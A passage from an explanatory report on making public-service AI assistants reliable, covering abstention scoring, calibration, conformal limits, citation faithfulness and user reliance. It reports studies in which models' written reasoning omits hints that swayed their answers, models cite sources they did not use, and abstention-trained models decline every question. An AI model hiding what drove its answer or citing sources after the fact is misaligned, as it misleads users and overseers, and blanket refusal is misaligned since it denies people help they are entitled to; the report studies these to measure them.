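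*Innovation* (2026) points out that an earlier version of the theory behind the bound defined truth only by the training distribution. If a model trained on Wikipedia produced a statement absent from Wikipedia, the theory counted it as a hallucination. The 2025 version separates true statements from false ones, but it covers only pretrained models. A model that later learns to decline can avoid the bound, because declining changes what it produces and makes δ large.

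### Scores that reward guessing

Many tests give one point for a right answer and nothing for either a wrong answer or "I don't know", so guessing can only raise the score. Kalai and colleagues examined ten widely used benchmarks and found that nine gave no credit for declining. *The Missing "I Don't Know"* (2026) found the same in four others: MMLU, HellaSwag, HumanEval and GSM8K.

OpenAI's article *Why language models hallucinate* (2025), which accompanied the paper, gives an example from SimpleQA. The older model, o4-mini, got 24% of the questions right and 75% wrong, while gpt-5-thinking-mini got 22% right and 26% wrong and declined to answer the rest. The older model scored higher on accuracy despite making almost three times as many errors. This shows that guessing can raise accuracy scores, but not how much benchmark scores influence what developers train models to do. OpenAI concedes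 that evaluations do not directly cause hallucinations.

The proposed remedy is to state a confidence threshold t in the instructions, and to give 1 point for a right answer, 0 for declining and −t/(1 − t) for an error. If the model has a probability p of being right, the expected score for answering is

p − (1 − p) × t/(1 − t),

which is positive only if p is greater than t. With t = 0.75 the penalty is 3 (the paper misprints it as 2). A model that is 80% sure should answer, because 0.8 − 0.2 × 3 = +0.2. At 70% it should decline, because 0.7 − 0.3 × 3 = −0.2.

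Two invented systems each receive 1,000 questions:

| System | Right | Wrong | Declined | Accuracy | Score with a penalty of 3 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 880 | 120 | 0 | 88% | 520 |
| B | 768 | 32 | 200 | 76.8% | 672 |

A has 112 more right answers and 88 more wrong ones than B, so B is better if the penalty for a wrong answer is more than 112/88, or about 1.3 points, which corresponds to a threshold of 56%. In the SimpleQA Verified results of Haas and colleagues, Claude Opus 4 declined most questions and GPT-4.1 almost none. By the same calculation, Claude scores higher than GPT-4.1 if the penalty for an error is more than about half a point.

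Kalai and colleagues consider it impractical for a general benchmark to base the penalty on real harm, because harm depends on the application and its users. The operator of a single service knows both. It can ask benefits advisers how many right answers would make up for one wrong one, and set a higher threshold for questions about eligibility than for questions about office opening hours. A single threshold would treat both kinds of error as equally bad, a limitation Kalai and colleagues acknowledge.

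### Choosing how much to answer

Coverage is the share of questions that the system answers. If every answer comes with a confidence score, the operator can decline all those below a cut-off. Raising the cut-off reduces coverage and, if the scores are informative, also reduces the error rate among the remaining answers. Suppose that A and B are the same model with different cut-offs, and that the operator tries two more:

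| Coverage | Wrong answers | Error rate among answers | Score, t = 0.75 | Score, t = 0.95 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 100% | 120 of 1,000 | 12% | 520 | −1,400 |
| 80% | 32 of 800 | 4% | 672 | 160 |
| 60% | 12 of 600 | 2% | 552 | 360 |
| 40% | 4 of 400 | 1% | 384 | 320 |

The error rate rises as coverage increases. If the scores were useless, the error rate would be 12% at every level of coverage, and declining would turn people away without lowering it.

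The operator should choose a point on the curve by looking at the accuracy of the answers each step adds, not the average accuracy. Going from 60% to 80% coverage adds 200 answers, of which 180 (90%) are right, so they are worth giving if t is 0.75 but not if it is 0.95. The last 200 answers are only 56% accurate, which is below both thresholds. The underlying rule is to answer only when the probability of being right exceeds a cost threshold. Moon (2026), in *Abstention Is Not Threshold Compliance*, traces this rule to work by Chow in 1970.

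The operator should choose the cut-off on one set of questions and measure the error rate on another, because the cut-off that looks best on the first set may do so partly by luck. The error rate is also least certain at the cautious end of the curve. For example, four errors in 400 answers are compatible with a true rate from 0.3% to 2.5%. The operator should also check coverage for each group of users, since a system might decline far more often when people write in a second language.

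### Estimating confidence

A system is calibrated if its stated confidence matches how often it is right. For example, 90% of the answers it gives with 90% confidence are correct. Calibration alone is not enough to determine which questions a system should decline. System A would be calibrated if it claimed 88% confidence for every answer, but no confidence cut-off could then separate the correct answers from the incorrect ones.

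The easiest method is to ask the model to state its confidence, though Moon notes that this tends to be too high. Operators can also ask the model in a fresh chat whether its answer is correct, and use the probability it assigns to "yes". They can adjust either number by comparing it with graded answers. If answers with a stated confidence of 90% are right 75% of the time, the system should treat 90% as 75%. Later training may disturb calibration, so operators should repeat this adjustment after each update. OpenAI's charts for GPT-4, which Kalai and colleagues reprint, show good calibration after pretraining and worse calibration after reinforcement learning, in which a model learns from rewards for its answers.

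Another method is to ask the same question several times and see whether the answers agree. *Soft-Community Kernel Rényi Spectrum for Semantic Uncertainty Estimation in Large Language Models* explains that a model that lacks the relevant knowledge may give incompatible answers. When Kalai and colleagues asked a model for Adam Kalai's birthday three times, it gave three different dates, all wrong.

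Simple comparison of the texts would treat "£12,000" and "twelve thousand pounds" as different answers. Semantic entropy, which Farquhar and colleagues used to detect hallucinations in a 2024 *Nature* paper, avoids this by first grouping answers with the same meaning. In its simplest form, if pᵢ is the share of answers in group i, the entropy is

H = −Σ pᵢ ln pᵢ.

If ten replies about the savings limit all mean £12,000, their semantic entropy, H, is 0 however they are worded. If eight mean £12,000 and two mean £10,000, H is 0.50, and if all ten have different meanings, H is 2.30. The system can decline to answer when H is above a chosen value.

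These methods detect uncertainty rather than error. Alansari and Luqman warn that uncertainty-based detection often fails when a model is confident in a wrong answer, and that consistency checks struggle with subtle factual errors. Ten replies based on last year's leaflet may all give the figure as £10,000, and ten replies that all omit the claim deadline would also pass as consistent. Generating repeated answers also adds cost and delay, so an operator might reserve it for questions about eligibility and money.

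### Conformal methods

Conformal methods set the cut-off in a way that guarantees a limit on errors, even if the confidence scores are poor. In one version, conformal risk control, the operator fixes a tolerable rate α and grades the system's answers to n questions. For each cut-off, it counts W, the number of questions that the system would have answered wrongly instead of declining. It then uses the lowest cut-off for which

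(W + 1)/(n + 1) ≤ α.

The probability that the system answers the next question wrongly is then at most α. In the example, 80% coverage gives 33/1,001, or 3.3%, which meets a limit of 3.5% but not 3%.

The main condition is that the next question is exchangeable with the graded ones, meaning it comes from the same source and could have appeared anywhere among them. A new savings limit in April, or a newspaper story that brings in different users, breaks this condition. The grades must also be correct.

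Even when the conditions hold, the guarantee is weaker than it may seem. It limits wrong answers as a share of all questions, including those the system declines, so the error rate among the questions it answers can be higher (4% in the example). The limit is an average across users, so care-home residents may fare much worse than others. It is also an average across the samples of questions the operator might have drawn, and an unlucky sample can produce a cut-off with an error rate above the limit. This is why 9,999 questions without an error are enough for a conformal limit of 1 in 10,000, whereas claiming that limit with 95% confidence takes about 30,000. A system that declines everything meets any limit, so a supplier who quotes such a guarantee should also state the coverage.

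### Instructions are not enough

Telling a model to answer only when it is more than 75% sure would be simpler, but the models Moon tested responded to the wording of the instruction rather than the threshold. Across 12 versions of four small open models, with a threshold of 0.75, adding a line that allowed only an answer or "I abstain" raised the average abstention rate from 20% to 91%. With that line in place, raising the threshold from 0.5 to 0.9 changed the rate by less than one percentage point. The models barely took the threshold into account even when Moon supplied the probability that an answer was correct, so that they only had to compare two numbers.

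Larger models do somewhat better. Moon reports that Kalai and colleagues later tested four leading models, which declined more often as the threshold rose but still scored worse at 0.75 and 0.9 than if they had declined every question. In *Honesty over Accuracy* (2025), 11 models answered 1,273 medical questions under various stated penalties and never abstained, although 6% to 36% of their answers were wrong. On harder science questions, GPT-4o declined about a fifth of the time when the penalty for an error was 100 points. *Are LLM Decisions Faithful to Verbal Confidence?* (2026) found that telling models to use their own confidence when deciding whether to answer changed almost nothing, although using that confidence to make the decision for them could have improved their scores.

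Training models to follow a threshold has had mixed results. *Mitigating LLM Hallucination via Behaviorally Calibrated Reinforcement Learning* (2025) reports that a model trained with different thresholds in its instructions declined equally often at every threshold. *Reinforcement Learning Done Right for Explicit Confidence Targets* (2026) presents a newer method meant to solve this problem. Rewarding abstention can also make a model decline too often, and in some training runs in *KARL* (2026) the model quickly began declining every question.

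For now, operators should apply the cut-off in ordinary program code, where a higher threshold can never lead to more answers. They also need to set it using their own users' questions. When Moon set an external cut-off using one collection of trivia questions and applied it to another, the cut-off scored worse at a threshold of 0.75 than the simple "I abstain" instruction.

### Results on a test that penalises errors

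Jackson, Keating and colleagues' *AA-Omniscience* (2025) puts 6,000 difficult questions on 42 topics, including health and law, to models without web search. The instructions say that declining is better than a wrong answer. The score is

100 × (right − wrong) / all questions,

so an error costs one point, equivalent to a threshold of 0.5. At its launch in November 2025, only three of 36 models scored above zero. Claude 4.1 Opus led with 4.8, and a program that declined every question would have come fourth.

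The test also reports a "hallucination rate", which is the number of wrong answers divided by the number of questions that the model did not get fully right. GPT-5 had a hallucination rate of 81% and an accuracy of 39%, so it was wrong on about 49% of all questions, not 81%.

Scores have risen since then. On 1 November 2026, Artificial Analysis' *AA-Omniscience v1.1* listed Gemini 4 Carbon first with 54, Claude Opus 5.5 second with 48 and Claude Fable 5.1 third with 46. Version 1.1 leaves out questions that had become too easy, which lowers most models' scores, so the rise from 4.8 to 54 probably understates the improvement.

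This ranking would change with a different penalty. Claude Fable 5.1 had the highest accuracy, 68%, and its score of 46 implies that it got about 22% of the questions wrong. Gemini 4 Carbon's score and its hallucination rate of 11% imply that it got about 59% right and 5% wrong. With a penalty of 3, Gemini would score about 45 and Claude about 2, though Claude might have declined more often if its instructions had mentioned that penalty. As with other tests of memory, these error rates would not carry over to a benefits assistant, but a supplier who quotes only accuracy is hiding a difference of this size.

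### The cost of declining too often

Gemini 4 Argon had the lowest hallucination rate on the same list, 4%, but was not among the top three by score. If Artificial Analysis ranked the same models on both measures, Argon must have answered fewer than about half of the questions correctly. In *KGHaluBench* (2026), which tests models' knowledge of people, places and other subjects, GPT-oss-20B declined 56% of the questions, and GPT-5-Mini and Claude Sonnet 4 declined about half. Llama 3.1 8B and Gemma 2 9B answered the same share of questions correctly, but Llama declined far more of the rest, so it hallucinated on 30% of all questions, against Gemma's 59%.

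Whether declining protects people depends on where they go next. Suppose A and B each receive a million questions a month and, as in the earlier harm calculation, 2% of wrong answers are serious and users act on 30% of those. A would cause 720 harmful outcomes and B 192. But B also turns away 200,000 people. If 1 in 1,000 of them loses a grant as a result, B's total rises to 392, still lower than A's. If more than about 1 in 380 do, B causes more harm than A. Evaluations should therefore report the answer rate alongside accuracy, as the criteria for GOV.UK Chat do.

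Declining does less harm when the reply still helps the user. *KGHaluBench* recommends "constructive abstention", in which the reply tells users how to find reliable information. If the documents don't explain whether money in a joint account counts as savings, the Heating Grant assistant could say so, give the rules it is sure of, and add the helpline number and the 31 January deadline. It could also answer and say that it is unsure, although users may not react to such wording as intended. If only a fact about the user is missing, the assistant should ask for it instead of declining.

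## Checking whether an explanation is faithful

When the Heating Grant assistant does answer, it can add a link to the leaflet and a sentence explaining its answer. Suppliers often present these as evidence that a service is trustworthy. The strength of that evidence depends on the kind of explanation, and the operator needs a different test for each kind.

| Explanation | What it could prove | How to test it |
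|---|---|---|
| Link to a source | The source supports the statement. | Compare the statement with the source. |
| Link to a source | The model took the statement from the source. | Change the source and ask again. |
| Stated reasons | These reasons determined the answer. | Change a fact or add a cue, and see whether the answer and the reasons change together. |
| Analysis of the model's internals | Certain components contributed to the output. | Alter those components and measure the effect. |

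### Whether the source supports the statement

Citation recall is the share of an answer's statements that its cited sources support. Citation precision is the share of its citations that support the statement they accompany. Suppose the assistant sends the woman with £11,000 a reply with five statements and six links:

| Statement | Links that support it | Links that do not |
|---|---|---|
| The minimum age is 66. | Leaflet | |
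| Savings must be below £12,000. | Leaflet | |
| Care-home residents cannot get the grant. | Leaflet | |
| You must claim by 31 January. | Claims page | A press release without the date |
| Most decisions take three weeks. | | A contact page without decision times |

Four of the five statements have support, so recall is 80%. Four of the six links support their statement, so precision is 67%. With low recall, the user can't confirm everything she reads, and with low precision she wastes time on useless pages.

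Adding citations for obvious statements can raise a reply's recall and precision. *Correctness is not Faithfulness in RAG Attributions* (Wallat, Heuss and colleagues, 2024) gives the example of a user who asked how long a character in the novel *The Choice* was in a coma. The model cited several documents for the book's title, which the user had supplied, and none for the answer of three months. If the assistant added ten trivial statements, each with a correct link, its recall would rise from 4/5 to 14/15 (93%) and its precision from 4/6 to 14/16 (88%). Operators should therefore report separate scores for critical statements, such as limits and deadlines.

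SourceCheckup, which Wu and colleagues published in *Nature Communications* in 2025, is the best-known application of such checks to health advice. Like FActScore, it splits an answer into statements, but it has a language model check them against the answer's own sources. An article from Stanford HAI describes an early round with five models, 1,200 questions and more than 40,000 pairs of statements and sources, in which four of the models made up a significant proportion of their sources. In the published version, even GPT-4o with web search failed to support about 30% of its statements, and nearly half of its answers were not fully supported. GPT-4o is now old, so an operator should use the same method to measure how often its own system makes unsupported statements.

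*When fluency outpaces provenance* separates three questions about a citation: whether the source exists, whether it supports the specific claim, and whether it is adequate for the user's situation. Citing last year's leaflet for the old savings limit would pass the first two tests but fail the third, which SourceCheckup does not cover. All three are easier to check if each statement has its own link. *Improving Reliability and Explainability of Medical Question Answering Through Atomic Fact-Checking* notes that ordinary retrieval makes it hard to trace each fact in a long medical answer to its source.

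### Whether the model used the source

A model can cite a source that supports a statement without having used that source to generate the statement. A model asked for the capital of Germany may answer "Berlin" from memory and then cite a retrieved page that confirms it. Wallat and colleagues call this post-rationalisation. They define a citation as faithful only if the model received the document, the document supports the statement, and the document had a causal effect on the statement.

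A woman who reads the cited leaflet and finds the right limit there is not harmed if the model gave the figure from memory instead of taking it from the leaflet. It matters more to the operator, because the safety case for the Heating Grant was based on the assumption that the assistant answers from the agency's pages, so that correcting a page corrects the answers. If the model answers from memory, it may keep giving the old limit after the agency has replaced the leaflet, even while linking to the new one.

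#### Planting words in another document

Wallat and colleagues tested Command R+, which Cohere had trained to give answers with citations. They took a short phrase from one of its answers, added it to a different document and asked the question again. A model that cites what it used should ignore the addition. When the new answer repeated the phrase, Command R+ cited the altered document for it 12% of the time if the document was a random one, 57% if it was relevant but previously uncited, and 55% if the model had already cited it for something else.

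Khan and Bhuyan's *Attributable Post-Rationalization in RAG Citations* (2026) repeated the test on a much smaller model, Qwen2.5-7B, and added a control without the planted words. When the researchers altered a relevant passage that the model had not cited, the citation moved to that passage for 9% to 15% of statements on three sets of questions based on Wikipedia, and for 3% on a set based on other web pages. In one case, the model had correctly named Heath Ledger as the actor who played the Joker and cited the article about him. When the researchers added "Heath Ledger plays the" to the plot summary of a Batman cartoon, the model cited that summary instead.

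The control matters most for passages that the model had already cited for another sentence. The researchers selected these passages because the model cited them, so the citation rate without the planted words was 100%. With the planted words, the rate was 79% to 90% when any citation of the passage counted, which would look alarming without the control. When the researchers counted only citations attached to the right sentence, the effect was 11 to 20 percentage points. An operator who runs this test should also count only those citations.

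Khan and Bhuyan acknowledge a more charitable reading of their results. Because the passage contains words from the answer after the planting, a model that cites it might be following the instruction to answer from the passages. That reading is hard to accept for the Joker example, where the added fragment breaks off before naming a role. Khan and Bhuyan did not check how often it applies.

They also tested three versions of the model that other teams had trained to search, with rewards for correct final answers. None cited more faithfully than the original, although the experiment would probably have detected an improvement of seven percentage points. Better accuracy is therefore not evidence that a model cites more faithfully.

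#### Changing the fact itself

In *Cited but Unused*, Abbas, Zia and Windridge (2026) used a more direct test. They replaced a number, usually a year, throughout the retrieved passages with a false one and asked the question again. The model had used the passages if its new answer contained the false number, and had relied on memory if it contained the original. They discarded most answers that contained both numbers or neither.

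Across six open models, the share of answers from memory ranged from 1.2% for the smallest to 15.7% for Llama 3.1 8B. Among the five Qwen models, which had up to 14 billion parameters, the share generally rose with size, but that trend can't be used to estimate the rate for today's much larger assistants. In the four models above 1.5 billion parameters, 89% to 100% of the answers from memory carried a citation, so a citation didn't indicate whether an answer came from memory.

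The models ignored the altered passages mainly on facts they had learned in training. Qwen2.5-7B could give the original number without any passages for 220 of the questions, and it ignored the altered passages on 13.2% of those, compared with 2.9% of the 205 questions where it could not. An old savings limit that thousands of web pages repeat is therefore the kind of fact a model is most likely to keep giving after the leaflet is updated.

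Abbas and colleagues tested a checker that compares statements with sources, and its scores distinguished answers from memory from answers based on the passages no better than chance. They attribute this to models choosing citations that agree with what they have written. That explanation fits ordinary use, where memory and source usually match, but it does not fit this experiment, in which none of Qwen2.5-7B's 35 answers from memory cited a passage containing the number in the answer. A competent checker should have noticed the contradiction, so the result also shows that the checker was weak. For the Heating Grant, a program that compares every amount and date in a reply with the cited page would catch a reply that gives £10,000 from memory but links to a leaflet that lists £12,000.

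In about a quarter of cases, the largest Qwen model instead gave both the number from the passage and the one from memory, with a note that the source appeared to be wrong. This helps when the source is wrong, but after a rule change it could lead a benefits assistant to cast doubt on the correct new limit.

An operator can run the same test on a rented model, because it requires control of the documents and not of the model. On a private copy of the document store, staff change £12,000 to £12,500 and ask a range of questions that depend on the limit. They should follow two lessons from Abbas and colleagues:

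- The old figure must disappear from titles as well as text. When the researchers first overlooked the titles, they overstated the rate of answers from memory roughly twofold.
- The change should be realistic. Qwen2.5-7B ignored 4.6% of changes of two to five years and 16.3% of changes of more than a century.

If the model answers none of 300 independent questions from memory, the rate of such answers is below about 1% by the rule of three. The test is particularly useful shortly before a real rule change, when staff can load the new leaflet early and count how many replies still give the old limit.

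### Whether the stated reasons are the real ones

Many current models write out their reasoning before they answer, and most will give reasons on request. Both could show which considerations determined the answer, if they are faithful. In the usual test, an evaluator asks a multiple-choice question, then repeats it with a hint towards another answer, such as a remark that a professor favours B. If the model switches to B, the evaluator checks whether its reasoning mentions the hint. If the model switches to the hinted answer on 200 of 1,000 questions and its reasoning mentions the hint in 50 of those cases, the score is 25%. Some answers would have switched anyway, so the evaluator should also repeat the questions without the hint and correct for those switches.

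The test can prove that an explanation is incomplete, but a good score covers only the hints that the evaluator tried. In a public service, the hint might be a user's remark, such as "My neighbour says I have too much money." If that remark changes the answer from "Yes" to "No", and the reply cites only the savings rule, the user won't learn that her neighbour's opinion affected the answer. Ramaswamy and colleagues found that such remarks changed the recommendations of ChatGPT Health.

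In *Reasoning Models Don't Always Say What They Think* (2025), Chen, Benton and colleagues at Anthropic reported average faithfulness scores of 25% for Claude 3.7 Sonnet and 39% for DeepSeek-R1. *Lie to Me* (2026) put DeepSeek-R1 at 74.8% and suggests three likely reasons for the difference: more explicit hints, possible updates to the model, and a judge with a broader definition of acknowledging a hint. A supplier who quotes a faithfulness score should therefore also state which hints and which judge produced it. Even at the higher figure, about a quarter of the influenced answers came without any mention of the hint.

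DeepSeek-R1 was released in January 2025, so neither figure describes the assistants people use now, and an operator has to test its own version. The operator should also grade the text that users see, which is often only the final answer. *Why Models Know But Don't Say* (2026) concerns cases in which a model's reasoning and its final answer differ in what they acknowledge. The reasoning of some newer models is also harder to read, and so harder to grade.

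METR, a research group that evaluates AI models, defended the usefulness of written reasoning in *CoT May Be Highly Informative Despite "Unfaithfulness"* (2025). A model can follow a simple hint without writing anything down, so its failure to mention the hint reveals little about harder tasks. When a problem is too complex to solve without intermediate steps, the model has to do more of its reasoning in writing, which makes the written steps more informative. This is a good argument for reading the reasoning when investigating a complicated failure. It is less reassuring for the Heating Grant, because a model can probably apply the grant's few simple conditions without writing them out.

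For eligibility questions, the operator can test the stated reasons by changing one fact at a time. If the assistant answers "Yes, because you are over 66 and your savings are below £12,000", the answer should become "No" when the savings are £13,000. It should stay the same when the user gives a different name or town. If a new name changes the answer, the stated reasons are incomplete. Passing the test shows that the reasons predict what the assistant will do, though not that they describe the model's internal process. Users need reasons that predict the answer so that they can notice when a wrong fact has affected it.

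### What analysis of the internals can show

Researchers can also look for the cause of an answer inside the model. They study features (the recognisable concepts mentioned earlier) and circuits (groups of components that together perform a task). To test whether a component matters, they change its activity and see what happens to the output. This gives stronger evidence than asking the model for its reasons, because they intervene on the mechanism directly.

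van Dort and Heuss (2026), in *How Do LLMs Cite?*, used this approach to study how Llama 3.1 8B comes to add a citation. They gave it the question "What is the capital of Uganda?" with the document "Kampala is the capital of Uganda", and again with an irrelevant document. They then copied the activity of single components from one run into the other. After the word "Kampala", the model can open a bracket for a citation or end the sentence with a full stop. The researchers measured its preference for the bracket and calculated, for each component,

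score = (patched − irrelevant) / (relevant − irrelevant).

Suppose the preference is +4 with the relevant document and −2 with the irrelevant one, a difference of 6. If copying one component from the first run into the second raises the preference from −2 to +1, the score is 3/6, meaning that component restores half of the difference.

The results suggest that the model cites largely because names match. An early layer marks "Uganda" as a word that appears in both the document and the question, middle layers pass this signal on, and late layers make the citation bracket more likely. Disrupting a single component in the middle layers removed more than 60% of the citing behaviour. Strengthening the components that favour citation by 20% restored over 90% of missing citations, which confirms that they influence the outcome. The model's internal representation of the answer was not among the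 strongest influences. If this holds more widely, it would help explain why a few planted words can move a citation.

But the researchers explained only how the model produced the bracket. They did not trace how it produced "Kampala", the word before it, so they can't say whether that answer came from the document or from memory. They studied one small model with short documents and simple questions, and their method identifies components but not the routes between them. On harder questions with several documents, the same adjustments raised the share of answers that cited exactly the right documents from 0.1% to only 2.4%.

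A complete account of a reply about the Heating Grant would have to explain the choice of every word and why the reply left out the care-home rule. It would also require access to the model's internals, which an operator who rents a model usually lacks. Researchers make a model's billions of numbers legible by grouping them into named features and circuits, but Pafla, Larson and colleagues (2026) argue in *Embodied Explainability and Ontological Obstacles* that readers may mistake the researchers' concepts for the model's own. For now, such work can help developers find faults, but it cannot show the woman with £11,000 why she received her answer.

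### Is a faithful account necessary?

Some argue that models whose answers nobody can faithfully explain should not be used for high-stakes decisions. Cynthia Rudin, a computer scientist, made the best-known case for this in *Stop Explaining Black Box Machine Learning Models for High Stakes Decisions and Use Interpretable Models Instead* (2019). Atakishiyev and colleagues define an interpretable model as one whose workings a person can understand without further processing, such as a small decision tree. Rudin argues that a separate explanation of an opaque model can't be entirely faithful, because an explanation that matched the model in every case would make the model unnecessary. If an explanation is right in 90% of cases, the user cannot tell which 10% it gets wrong. She adds that for data with meaningful categories, simple models are often as accurate as opaque ones.

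Pafla and colleagues illustrate the advantage with an invented clinic that decides whether to fast-track patients with chest pain. A patient gets 1 point for an abnormal heart tracing, 1 for a raised level of troponin (a sign of heart damage) and 0.5 for being over 65, and loses 1 if the pain has a clear cause unrelated to the heart. The clinic fast-tracks anyone with at least 2 points. A 70-year-old with an abnormal tracing has 1.5 points, and a raised troponin result then brings the total to 2.5. Anyone can see what changed the decision and challenge it. When a doctor asks the clinic's chatbot what would reverse its recommendation to fast-track, it says a normal troponin result together with a less worrying heart tracing. When the doctor asks what would happen if only the troponin result changed, it says that depends on the overall picture.

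In *Artificial Intelligence and Black-Box Medical Decisions* (2019), the ethicist Alex John London takes the opposite view, that evidence of accuracy in a particular use should count for more than an account of the mechanism. Doctors prescribed aspirin for nearly a century before anyone understood how it relieves pain, and it is still uncertain why lithium stabilises mood. They had good reason to use both, because patients improved. Doctors have also adopted treatments because of plausible theories that later proved wrong. On this view, good test results and checkable sources are enough for an operator.

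Rudin's side has a strong reply to the comparison with medicines. A supplier can change a model overnight, whereas every aspirin tablet has the same composition. A trial also shows how well a treatment works on average, but the woman wants to know whether her own answer is right. And a doctor who can notice when something goes wrong often supervises patients taking medicines, while people who use a model directly have nobody in that role.

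London's side can answer that operators should keep the model version fixed and repeat the tests after each change, as the safety case already requires. A visible rule can also be wrong: anyone can see that age counts for half a point in the clinic's score, but checking whether it should requires data on patients. The most practical objection is that no interpretable model can read a free-text message about someone's savings and reply in plain English, so an operator that ruled out opaque models could not offer the service.

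For the Heating Grant, the operator can combine both approaches. The language model can extract the woman's age, savings and residence from her message, and ordinary program code can apply the rule. The reply then lists the facts used and the conditions met, and this account is faithful because the code made the decision. The model may still misread the message, but the woman can correct a wrong fact when she sees it, and testing can measure how often the model misreads messages. Where the rules are this clear, Rudin's demand is practical to meet, and an operator who lets the model decide eligibility should explain why.

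London's position is more persuasive for questions about symptoms, which rarely reduce to four conditions. Requiring a faithful explanation would rule out every current language model, including any that gave safer advice than the alternatives people now use. However, sampling a model's answers can't establish how often it makes the gravest and rarest errors. Medicine regulators face the same limit with very rare side effects and rely on reports after approval. This is defensible only if the product has already shown a large benefit and somebody is looking for the harm.

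## How readers respond to sources, explanations and warnings

A link or a stated reason protects the woman with £11,000 only if it helps her notice a wrong answer. Even a faithful explanation may fail to do this. She might accept a wrong "No" because it comes with a well-written reason, or never open the link that would have shown her the mistake. An explanation's usefulness therefore has to be measured on readers, and *Enhancing Understanding of Language Models with Varied Explanations* (Sun, 2026) treats it as separate from both faithfulness and plausibility.

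### Appropriate reliance

Appropriate reliance means accepting correct answers and rejecting wrong ones. Researchers measure it by showing people both kinds of answer and recording how often they accept each. As an example with invented figures, suppose the operator of the Heating Grant assistant tries three versions.

| Version | Readers accept a correct answer | Readers accept a wrong answer | Harmful outcomes a month |
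|---|---|---|---|
| Answer only | 70% | 60% | 600 |
| Answer with fluent reasons | 85% | 80% | 800 |
| Answer with the rule quoted from the leaflet | 75% | 40% | 400 |

The last column is based on the 600 harmful outcomes in the earlier calculation, on the assumption that they rise and fall with the share of readers who accept wrong answers. The version with fluent reasons would probably score highest in a satisfaction survey, and if nine answers in ten are correct, it leads the most readers to the right choice between accepting and rejecting. But it adds 200 harmful outcomes a month even though the model makes no more errors. A feature that raises trust in every answer may be good for take-up, but a safeguard has to reduce the acceptance of wrong answers.

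*Hallucinations in Organization-backed AI advisors* (Blanchard, Garvey and O'Laughlin, 2026) divides the process leading to acceptance into scepticism (recognising that an answer may need checking), verification (checking it against another source) and reliance (letting it affect the decision). A reader can be sceptical and not check, or check and miss the error. All 18 studies in the paper's table examine reliance, but only six examine verification and two scepticism. When a warning fails, researchers therefore often can't tell whether readers overlooked it, noticed it but didn't check, or checked unsuccessfully, and each problem needs a different remedy.

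### Explanations and sources

Kim, Vaughan and colleagues (2025) ran the clearest experiment on explanations and sources, reported in *Fostering Appropriate Reliance on Large Language Models*. They gave 308 American adults eight difficult factual questions, each with an answer from a fictitious assistant called Theta. Half of the answers were wrong. Each answer came with an explanation, three clickable sources, both or neither.

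| The answer came with | Accepted when correct | Accepted when wrong |
|---|---|---|
| Neither | 67.2% | 78.2% |
| Explanation | 78.2% | 82.8% |
| Sources | 73.4% | 68.2% |
| Both | 79.9% | 76.9% |

In the first row, participants accepted wrong answers more often than correct ones, probably because the researchers chose questions that most people get wrong. Explanations raised acceptance of both kinds of answer. Sources raised acceptance of correct answers and lowered acceptance of wrong ones, as an operator would want. However, these sources were real, relevant and mostly accurate. Kim and colleagues warn that poor sources might only make a wrong answer look more trustworthy.

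The best format depends on how often the assistant is right. Each question had two possible answers, so anyone who rejected a wrong answer automatically gave the right one. If the assistant is right with probability q, the share of correct decisions is

0.734q + 0.318(1 − q) with sources only, and

0.799q + 0.231(1 − q) with both.

Sources alone are better if the assistant is right less than about 57% of the time. If it is right 90% of the time, people would make the correct decision 69% of the time with sources alone and 74% of the time with sources and an explanation. At that accuracy, the operator should leave out the explanation only if accepting a wrong answer is at least seven times as bad as rejecting a correct one. That could well be true of a wrong "No" about eligibility. The calculation assumes that people would react the same way to an assistant that is usually right, which the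 experiment did not test.

Some of the explanations for wrong answers contradicted themselves. One included the claim that more than two thirds of South Americans live in Brazil, but gave populations of 213 million for Brazil and 430 million for the continent. Participants accepted 69.7% of wrong answers when the explanation contradicted itself and 83.3% when it was consistent. Only three questions produced contradictions, so the difference may partly reflect the questions. It still suggests that readers use visible clues to errors, and that an editor who removes contradictions from replies without correcting the answers could make errors harder to spot.

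### How often people open the sources

Of the 308 participants in this experiment, 189 never opened a source and 45 opened at least one every time they could. Participants opened a source in 26% of the tasks that offered them. When Theta was wrong, those who opened a source gave the right answer 37% of the time, compared with 24% for those who didn't. Opening a source may not explain the whole difference, because careful people may be more likely to open one. Even after opening a source, participants accepted the wrong answer in 63% of cases.

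People also overstate how much they check. In Kim, Liao and Vorvoreanu's 2024 experiment with medical questions, participants clicked links in 31% to 35% of answers, depending on the group, but reported relying on their own reading of the linked pages for 64% to 72%. Some may have counted reading the list of links as reading the pages. One participant explained that if a link's title agreed with the AI, the answer must be right.

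Being watched also seems to affect how often people click. When Kim and colleagues asked 16 people to think aloud while they used ChatGPT, the click rate was 64%. All these figures come from paid volunteers answering set questions. A claimant with her own money at stake might check more often, and someone reading on a phone might check less, so an operator needs to log clicks on its own service.

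### Expressing doubt

The medical experiment mainly tested wording. Kim, Liao and Vorvoreanu had 404 people answer eight yes/no questions and let them all search the web. Three groups also saw answers adapted from Microsoft's Copilot, half of which were wrong. In two of these groups, some answers opened by expressing doubt, either in the first person ("I'm not sure, but...") or impersonally ("It's not clear, but...").

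| Group | Gave the same answer as the AI | Gave the correct answer |
|---|---|---|
| AI, no doubt expressed | 80.9% | 63.9% |
| AI, first-person doubt | 74.8% | 72.8% |
| AI, impersonal doubt | 77.6% | 67.9% |
| No AI | 58.4% | 74.2% |

First-person doubt made people significantly more accurate, mostly because they accepted fewer wrong answers. The impersonal wording had a weaker effect that could be due to chance. First-person doubt also made people less willing to use the system, which an operator may see as a drawback. The group without AI did best, but the assistant was wrong half the time, so this is a poor test of whether AI helps. A more telling result is that the group without AI used a web search for 93% of its answers, compared with 19% for the group whose AI expressed no doubt.

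Small changes in how an answer expresses confidence can greatly affect whether people rely on it. In *Relying on the Unreliable* (2024), people relied on an answer 4% of the time if it began "I'm not sure, maybe it's", 52% if it began "I'm pretty sure it's" and 96% if it began "I am certain it's". The rates are all multiples of 4%, which suggests about 25 judgements per phrase, so only the large differences are informative. A developer who lets the model choose its own expressions of confidence gives up control over this effect.

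#### What readers infer from an ordinary answer

Without such phrases, readers have to guess how sure the model is. In *What Large Language Models Know and What People Think They Know*, Steyvers, Tejeda and colleagues (2024) asked 301 people to estimate the probability that a model's answer was correct. They compared these estimates with the model's internal probabilities, which users don't normally see.

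One measure was the chance that a randomly chosen correct answer gets a higher confidence score than a randomly chosen wrong one, where guessing gives 0.5 and perfect discrimination gives 1. The three models' internal probabilities scored between 0.75 and 0.78, but people who read the models' ordinary explanations scored only 0.59 or 0.60. The probabilities thus contained information about the models' errors that the explanations did not convey. People's estimates were also less calibrated than the models', and were generally too high on multiple-choice questions.

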